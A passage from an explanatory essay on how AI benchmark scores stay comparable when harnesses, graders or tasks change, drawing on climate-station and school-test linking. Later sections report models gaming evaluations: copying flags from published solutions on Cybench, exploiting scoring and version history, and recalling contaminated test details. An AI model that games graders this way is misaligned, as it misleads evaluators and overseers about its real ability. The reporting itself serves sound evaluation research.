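Models can disappear quickly. A third-party list, *Anthropic models*, classes Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as retired. METR used Sonnet 3.7 in its crossed comparison of tasks and software in January 2026, so an evaluator who chose it then as a permanent reference would already have lost it. METR's changeover also left a wide range for Opus 4.1's horizon, and an outside evaluator who wanted to narrow that range would now need Anthropic's help.

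According to the same list, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is usually long enough for a last set of runs, like those METR made with two OpenAI models that were being retired. An evaluator who expects to change harness within about a year could use the notice period to run the old model under the planned setup, even if the setup is unfinished, and store the full answers.

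### Anchor models

Anchor models are a fixed group that an evaluator reruns at every changeover. This method depends on the anchors staying the same and responding to a new harness as other models do. The evaluator can keep the anchors the same by choosing models with published weights and running them on the same software each time, rather than relying on a hosting company.

As with laboratory controls, the second assumption is harder to satisfy, because open models may differ systematically from closed ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks. If an open model has adapted to one popular test format, a new prompt template could lower its score more than it lowers closed models' scores, and the evaluator would then overcorrect the closed models' scores.

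Anchors also become less useful over time. As benchmarks get harder, an old model's score approaches zero, and a harness that would raise a strong model's score by 10 points may not change the old model's at all. A model that scores close to 100% has little room to show an improvement. The evaluator therefore has to add stronger anchors from time to time, and should run each new one alongside those it will replace during at least one changeover.

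Replacing anchors creates a chain of corrections, and errors accumulate along it. Suppose each correction has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. After four changeovers, the conversion from the first harness to the last has a standard error of √4 × 1.5 = 3 points, or a 95% margin of about 6 points. Climatologists can do little about this, but an evaluator who has archived the first harness can run some current models under both the first and the last, and measure the whole shift in one step.

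### Control items

Control items, the questions that stay in the benchmark through every revision, are especially useful for noticing unannounced changes. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 200 questions every month to an open model on the evaluator's own computers and to a commercial model on a company's servers. If both scores fall, the likely cause is the harness, which both models share. If only the commercial model's score falls, the company has probably changed the model or its hosting. The reasoning is the same as with stations A, B and C.

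Scores alone don't detect small changes reliably. If 13% of outcomes change on a plain rerun, as in Liu and Han's hard set, the difference between two runs on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a silent shift of 4 points could easily pass for chance. Comparing the text of the answers is more sensitive. With randomness turned off and the same hardware, the open model should write nearly the same answers each month. If many of them suddenly differ, that suggests a change in the prompt or settings, even if the score hasn't moved.

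Control items are less reliable for linking old and new models. A stored model can't learn the questions, but developers may train later models on text that contains them, which would raise those models' scores for reasons unrelated to ability or the harness. The items must also test whatever changed. Short questions, for example, will not reveal a fault that affects agents only after their hundredth step.

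### One scale for many benchmarks

If both the model and the harness are gone, other benchmarks can play the part of neighbouring stations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, place all models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each AI model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

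score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. The researchers choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit published scores, so the method needs no new runs. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

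The method depends on benchmarks having models in common. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers have to fix a zero point, and they use the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, each group would have its own arbitrary zero point, and the data could not connect the two. This is why the researchers excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

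An analyst can treat the benchmark before and after the changeover as two separate tests, each with its own difficulty and slope. The estimated shift then varies with a model's capability, which is an improvement on a single offset. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a current index of this kind, gives the benchmark ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of about 145. If a new harness lowered its difficulty by 5 units, a model with a capability of 145 would rise from 48% to 72%, but one at 160 would rise only from 96% to 98%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, the same change would raise the first model's score by only 10 points.

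Epoch AI's index already treats one revised benchmark this way. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has an old and a new version, which Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists separately. In the old version, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers turned out to contain errors. Epoch AI therefore rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%, which turns 40% into 70%. The rescaling is correct only if no model got credit for a faulty problem.

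When a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the score from the new version. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, a problem Ho and colleagues also describe, but it leaves out the direct overlap. Only the models' scores on other benchmarks then link the two versions.

### How well a common scale fills a gap

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues call false but useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions while several Claude models fell short. An analyst who linked an old and a new coding test mainly through Claude models could therefore mistake the models' strength at coding for a change in the test's difficulty.

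For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation between models on average. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that leaves a typical error of about 9 points and a 95% margin of about 17. The margin for a missing score is probably wider, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same scores it was predicting. The invented overlap with five models had a margin of 9 points, so even a small real overlap may give a better estimate.

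METR's time horizons provide a harder test. Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting capability *C* into a horizon in minutes, exp(3.69 *C* − 4.58). The table compares the horizons this formula gives for their published capabilities with METR's horizons from before the January changeover.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's old horizon (minutes) | Error |
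|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5.4 | −30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | −34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | −50% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | +15% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | +31% |

The formula ranks the models correctly and roughly matches their horizons, which range from a few minutes to over two hours. It could help to place a model that METR never tested. But its errors are about as large as the changes caused by METR's new tasks and software, so it could not have measured those changes. It underestimates the horizons of both Claude models, which fits their unusual strength in coding, since many of METR's tasks involve software. The comparison may slightly overstate the formula's accuracy, because the researchers fitted it to METR's data on a random selection of models that may include some of these.

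### When the neighbours change too

WMO wants neighbouring stations to stay the same while a station changes, and benchmark scores rarely meet that standard. The benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself have consistent setups, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest. This is reasonable for measuring a model's best performance, but the score then also depends on how many setups people tried.

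Evaluators also can't use a common scale to detect changes that happen everywhere at once. If most evaluators adopted better scaffolds in the same year, the new models' scores would rise on many benchmarks together, and the rise would appear in the fit as an improvement in the models. For the same reason, nobody could have found the Spanish screen change by comparing Spanish stations. An evaluator could separate the effect of the scaffolds from that of the models only by rerunning some older models with the new scaffolds.

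Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of the leading models' capabilities in about April 2024, when the rate of improvement nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's horizons also seem to have started growing faster in 2024, which supports a real acceleration. But when Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated records without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and they recommend using it only to flag changes for further study.

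Past values in an index of this kind can also change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value can shift slightly when results for other models arrive, even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it may revisit these reference points. They only define the units. Nobody has to rerun the two models, so the reference points can't be used to detect a change in a harness. Anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same edition of the index, since a value saved last year may be on a slightly different scale.

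## When old and new scores measure different things

Replicas, anchor models and common scales can all supply a missing correction, but a correction makes sense only if the old and new setups measure the same quantity. Two thermometers at one station both measure air temperature. A coding benchmark might measure the ability to repair software, or only the ability to make a particular set of tests pass. Two harnesses can give similar scores while measuring different quantities, and an overlap will not always reveal this.

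### Readings that no offset can repair

Climatologists meet this problem when automatic instruments replace human observers. Automatic gauges that record total precipitation without separating snow from rain caused what Street and colleagues call "essentially an information loss" rather than a break. Suppose 12 mm of rain falls one December day and snow equivalent to 12 mm of water falls the next. The gauge records 12 mm both times, so no formula can recover the snowfall from the readings alone. A climatologist could guess it from the air temperature, but that would be a new estimate from other data. In Toronto, advisers to snow-removal contractors needed the missing figures, so people on seasonal contracts measure snow by hand at one station.

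Visibility presents the same difficulty as cloud cover, because an observer judges it partly subjectively and over a much wider area than an automatic station samples. But for temperature, pressure, humidity and total precipitation, Street and colleagues consider automatic readings at least comparable with human ones and want services to establish transfer functions. The same change of station can therefore leave some records convertible and others not. A change of harness may likewise let an evaluator convert the scores on a benchmark's arithmetic questions but require a new series for its essays.

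### What interchangeable scores require

Educational testers have a theory of this problem because they can't reuse the same exam questions every year. It goes back to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. Its makers produced several versions to prevent cheating, then had to check that the versions were equally hard. Dorans argues in *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments* that the need for comparable scores applies to any type of measurement, including measures of health.

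Equating is the strongest link between two tests. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains that people can use equated scores interchangeably for any purpose, as if they came from one test. Equating corrects only for unintended differences in difficulty, and it has six requirements. Both versions must measure the same construct, testers' term for the measured quantity. The conditions must be the same, including the instructions, layout, timing, scoring and permitted aids. Both versions must be highly and equally reliable. At every level of ability, it should make no difference to test takers which version they get (equity). The conversion must be the same whichever group the testers use to estimate it. Finally, the conversion must be symmetrical, so that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score.

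Moses describes these requirements as aspirations and notes that critics have called them impractical or even impossible. But they show how far a typical harness change is from equating. A new template changes the instructions and layout, a new scaffold changes the aids, and a new grader changes the scoring. METR's new tasks also slightly changed the quantity being measured, by its own account.

Testers can still link scores that measure different things, but the links are weaker. The table follows the definitions in the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), part of a report on American school tests, and adds the nearest equivalent for AI benchmarks.

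| Link | What the two tests have in common | Nearest equivalent for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Blueprint, difficulty, reliability and conditions | Two random draws from one pool of questions, under one harness |
| Calibration | A framework, but not length or statistical properties | A benchmark and its shortened version |
| Projection | People who took both, but not necessarily a construct | Predicting human verdicts from automatic ones |
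| Moderation | Neither specifications nor test takers | Matching two leaderboards that list different models |

Projection is easy to mistake for conversion. Suppose that models average 50 points under the old harness and 60 under the new one, with a standard deviation of 10 under both and a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of scores. (The numbers are invented.) A symmetrical conversion adds 10 points, so a model with 70 gets 80, and converting back returns 70. The best prediction instead shrinks the model's distance from the average:

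predicted new score = 60 + 0.8 · (old score − 50)

The model with an old score of 70 now gets 76. Predicting its old score from 76 gives 50 + 0.8 · 16 = 62.8, not 70. The predicted scores also have a standard deviation of only 8. If an evaluator filled half of a record with predictions, those models would look more alike than the models with measured scores, and fewer of them would appear at the top or bottom. Prediction is suitable for estimating what one withdrawn model would have scored, but not for converting a whole record to a new scale.

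Two harnesses can also differ in reliability, and an offset that equalizes their average scores doesn't remove that difference. The National Research Council repeats testers' lore that a candidate who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because its larger error gives a better chance of a lucky result. Suppose a model's true score is 45% and its developer wants to report at least 50%. The model would reach 50% less than 1% of the time on a harness with a standard error of 2 points, but 16% of the time on one with a standard error of 5 points.

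Links between school tests often fail because the right score conversion differs between groups of students. When researchers linked North Carolina's state test to a national one, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. For AI benchmarks, the groups are model families. A conversion that suited most models on Hugging Face's leaderboard would have been badly wrong for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

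Only some of the requirements held when Virginia switched from one commercial test to another in 1997. The state had a sample of students take both tests. In some subjects, the content seemed too different for a link between the scores to be meaningful. In eighth-grade mathematics, the correlation was 0.81 among 596 students, so scores on one test explained about two thirds of the variation in scores on the other. Predictions from the old test matched the next year's results well for the state as a whole, but much less consistently for individual districts.

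### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to follow national trends. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the unexplained results had delayed publication by at least four months.

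*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. NAEP had changed its assessment process between the two years, and Beaton and colleagues thought these changes might have caused the fall but could not estimate their effect from existing data. A panel of experts then concluded that the changes were responsible and that reading had not really declined. One panellist, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed and argued that the decline was real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

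NAEP needed an overlap to settle the matter, and in 1988 it ran a bridge study using both the 1984 and 1986 tests. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues reanalysed the anomaly in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Education Week's summary (1990), they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. A small part of the large apparent decline was therefore probably real, so Chall was partly right. The rest probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The National Research Council adds that the investigators found many very small effects, none of which could have caused the fall alone.

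The case shows that keeping the same questions doesn't guarantee that a test measures the same thing, and that a bridge study can separate a change in the test from a change in the students. But Zwick and colleagues described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP officials again decided not to publish the 1986 scores because they didn't trust them.

The 1990 report ends with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommends that new questions count towards long-term trends only after NAEP has used them in two consecutive assessments. Zwick (1992) points out that such a rule is hard to follow because NAEP must also keep up with changes in school curricula and testing methods. NAEP handles this partly by running a separate assessment for long-term trends, though a white paper from the National Assessment Governing Board discusses whether to keep it, drop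 it or merge it with the main one. An evaluator could similarly use an old harness for the trend and a newer one for current ability, but would have to run both.

### Unit tests and maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how closely a coding benchmark's automatic grader agrees with the maintainers whose judgement it replaces. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Four of them, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from Epoch AI's stored runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so human experts were in effect regrading existing work.

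METR also included 47 of the original human patches, without telling the maintainers which they were. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, scores from unit tests averaged 24.2 points higher than scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor code quality and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported fault.

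METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, which partly determines the direction of the gap. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 faults and found only one fault for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The adjustment is also uncertain, because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches and has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. But the gap is even larger without the adjustment, at 34.9 points, so there is little doubt that it exists.

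An evaluator could not correct other unit-test scores by subtracting 24.2 points, because the gap varied between repositories and between models. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Almost the same number of patches from Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Claude models.

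| Model | Horizon by unit tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by unit tests and joint last when scored by maintainers. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Even so, with ratios ranging from 2 to 20, a single conversion factor is unlikely to work.

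The evidence about progress over time is much weaker. Scores from maintainers grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from unit tests, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. METR calls this only weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores grew faster, though that estimate is noisy too. If the true difference is 9.6 points a year, METR would need about two and a half times as many patches for an 80% chance of detecting it. A trend based on unit tests may therefore have roughly the right slope, even though unit-test scores greatly overstate how much of the work is mergeable.

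Maintainers' verdicts measured how often an agent's first attempt was good enough to merge, so they don't measure general coding ability either. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

### Getting the answer without doing the task

Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Its grader checks only whether the flag is correct, so an agent that copies the flag from a published solution also passes. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, which means that the agent uses information the evaluators did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation.

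In *Every Model Cheats*, a report from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 challenges with web search and no instruction against looking up solutions. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 78 of the 210 passes showed signs of cheating. If those don't count as passes, the rate falls to 26.1%. A judge model read every transcript but tended to miss evidence in those with more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands. People reviewed the unresolved cases.

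| Model | Passes out of 23 | Passes without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pass the same number of tasks, but their counts of clean passes differ by seven. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could produce differences of about four tasks, so this difference is probably real. No formula based only on the number of passes could reproduce it, because it would give both models the same score.

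Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of the runs they examined. The rates differ partly because Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the competition as cheating, even if it didn't lead to a solution. They also gave no instruction against cheating in this condition, while other evaluations may have discouraged it.

The 26.1% somewhat understates the models' ability to solve the challenges, because it counts every pass with a shortcut as a failure, even when the model could have passed without one. When the researchers told the models not to search for solutions, the average clean rate rose to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 challenges, all cleanly, up from eight clean passes before.

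### A change with no new harness

The measured quantity can also change while the tasks, harness and grader stay the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, has caused this in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, which many model developers use for training.

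To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

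OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. Its examples are good evidence that exposure occurred and sometimes helped. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score, so it could account for most of the recent gains or only a small part.

Prior exposure to a benchmark helps a model more when the tests are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would soon have depended on knowing what the tests required. METR's maintainers found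 far fewer valid patches among those the tests had rejected. However, METR checked a small, non-random selection, and OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed.

Rerunning an old model would not reveal contamination in newer ones, and an overlap between two harnesses that use the same tasks could miss it too. Schools have a similar problem when test results have consequences. The National Research Council reports that scores in Kentucky and North Carolina improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. As teaching matched a state's test more closely, the test became easier for each new group of students, and a link to NAEP made in the early years went out of date.

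OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which it found less contaminated. But Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit that flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus models' passes there because the agents had exploited the project's version history. Switching benchmarks can therefore reduce one source of error in the scores while leaving another.

### Why agreement today may not last

These cases support a general argument about what an overlap can establish.

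1. An overlap compares two graders only on answers from models that already exist.
2. Graders that respond to different features of an answer can still agree, as long as those features occur together.
3. A new model may give answers in which they no longer occur together.
4. Agreement during an overlap therefore doesn't show that the graders will agree on later models.

Cybench illustrates the second and third premises. An agent without access to published solutions or the evaluation's own files normally has to break into the system to find the flag, so a grader that checks the flag and a reviewer who checks the method would nearly always agree. Once the agent can search the web, the grader and reviewer may disagree on many of its passes. The kind of task matters too. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier work by METR in which models exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks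 and in more than 30% on another, so an overlap on the first set would have given false reassurance about the second.

A larger sample of the same models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two graders agree on all of 300 randomly chosen answers. An evaluator can be 95% confident that the graders disagree on no more than about 1% of answers from those models. If a later model uses a new approach in 20% of its answers, and one grader accepts all of these while the other rejects them, the two scores will differ by about 20 points. The 1% limit doesn't cover these answers because the sample contained none like them.

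One objection is that climatologists rely on the same kind of induction. People trust a thermometer adjustment based on past comparisons, although nobody has compared the two thermometers on next summer's days. If the argument ruled out every inference from observed cases to new ones, it would rule out climatology too and give no special reason to doubt benchmarks.

But climatologists can rely on physics as well as a record of past agreement. Both thermometers settle close to the temperature of their surroundings, and climatologists know what can make them differ, such as sunlight, weak wind or a slow response, and roughly by how much. They can even predict a disagreement nobody has observed at that station. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so they know a mercury thermometer will stop working on a colder day, even if the coldest day of the overlap was only −20 °C. There is no comparable theory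 of how far unit tests and maintainers can diverge. Developers can also train models to satisfy a grader, a complication that doesn't arise with thermometers because the air doesn't adapt to them.

The two fields differ in degree. If two programs compare a number with the same answer key, they can disagree only about how to find and read the number, and an evaluator can test most of the possibilities. This is fairly close to comparing two thermometers. Unit tests and maintainers are more like a ceilometer and a human observer, which may agree for a month of clear skies and then disagree when scattered clouds arrive. Agreement between two graders is weaker evidence that they will agree on a new kind of model when the evaluator knows less about why they agree.

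### Checks on whether the quantity is the same

Even without a theory, evaluators can look for signs that the old and new scores measure different things, such as a shift that varies between groups of models or over time. The National Research Council recommends estimating a link separately for each relevant group and repeating the comparison later, because links that look good at first often fail soon after. An evaluator could estimate the shift separately for each developer's models and check whether it changes with release date, as METR did. Similar shifts across models with very different training are better evidence that a link holds than a precise average over a few closely related models.

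Reading the answers that graders disagree on can show why their scores differ. If one grader can't parse fractions, the evaluator can fix that grader. If one checks whether other developers could maintain the code and the other doesn't, they measure different quantities, and both may be working as intended. Reviewers should also read some answers that both graders accepted, because both can miss the same shortcut.

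The most informative check is often a separate measure that neither grader uses and that developers have had little chance to train for. *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time* notes that a drifting standard is difficult to detect from a test's own scores, but feasible to detect with a second test that hasn't drifted. Researchers found that gains on high-stakes state tests tended not to appear on NAEP. Similarly, if new models gain 10 points on a public coding benchmark but nothing on equally difficult private tasks, the public score probably reflects something besides coding ability.

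New private tasks, unreleased security challenges and maintainers' decisions could serve as outside criteria, but none is permanent. Developers may start to train for them, and METR expects that maintainers' standards could shift as agents write more of the code. An evaluator would also have to show that the criterion is closer than the benchmark to the intended quantity, and that quantity depends on what people want to know. A company choosing a coding agent may care most about mergeable patches, while a security agency may want to know whether an agent can get the flag by any means.

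If the two graders measure different quantities, the evaluator can keep both and publish two series, much as the Toronto station has an automatic total for precipitation and a separate hand measurement of snow. Running both graders on each new model takes more work than applying an offset, but it shows whether the gap between their scores is growing.
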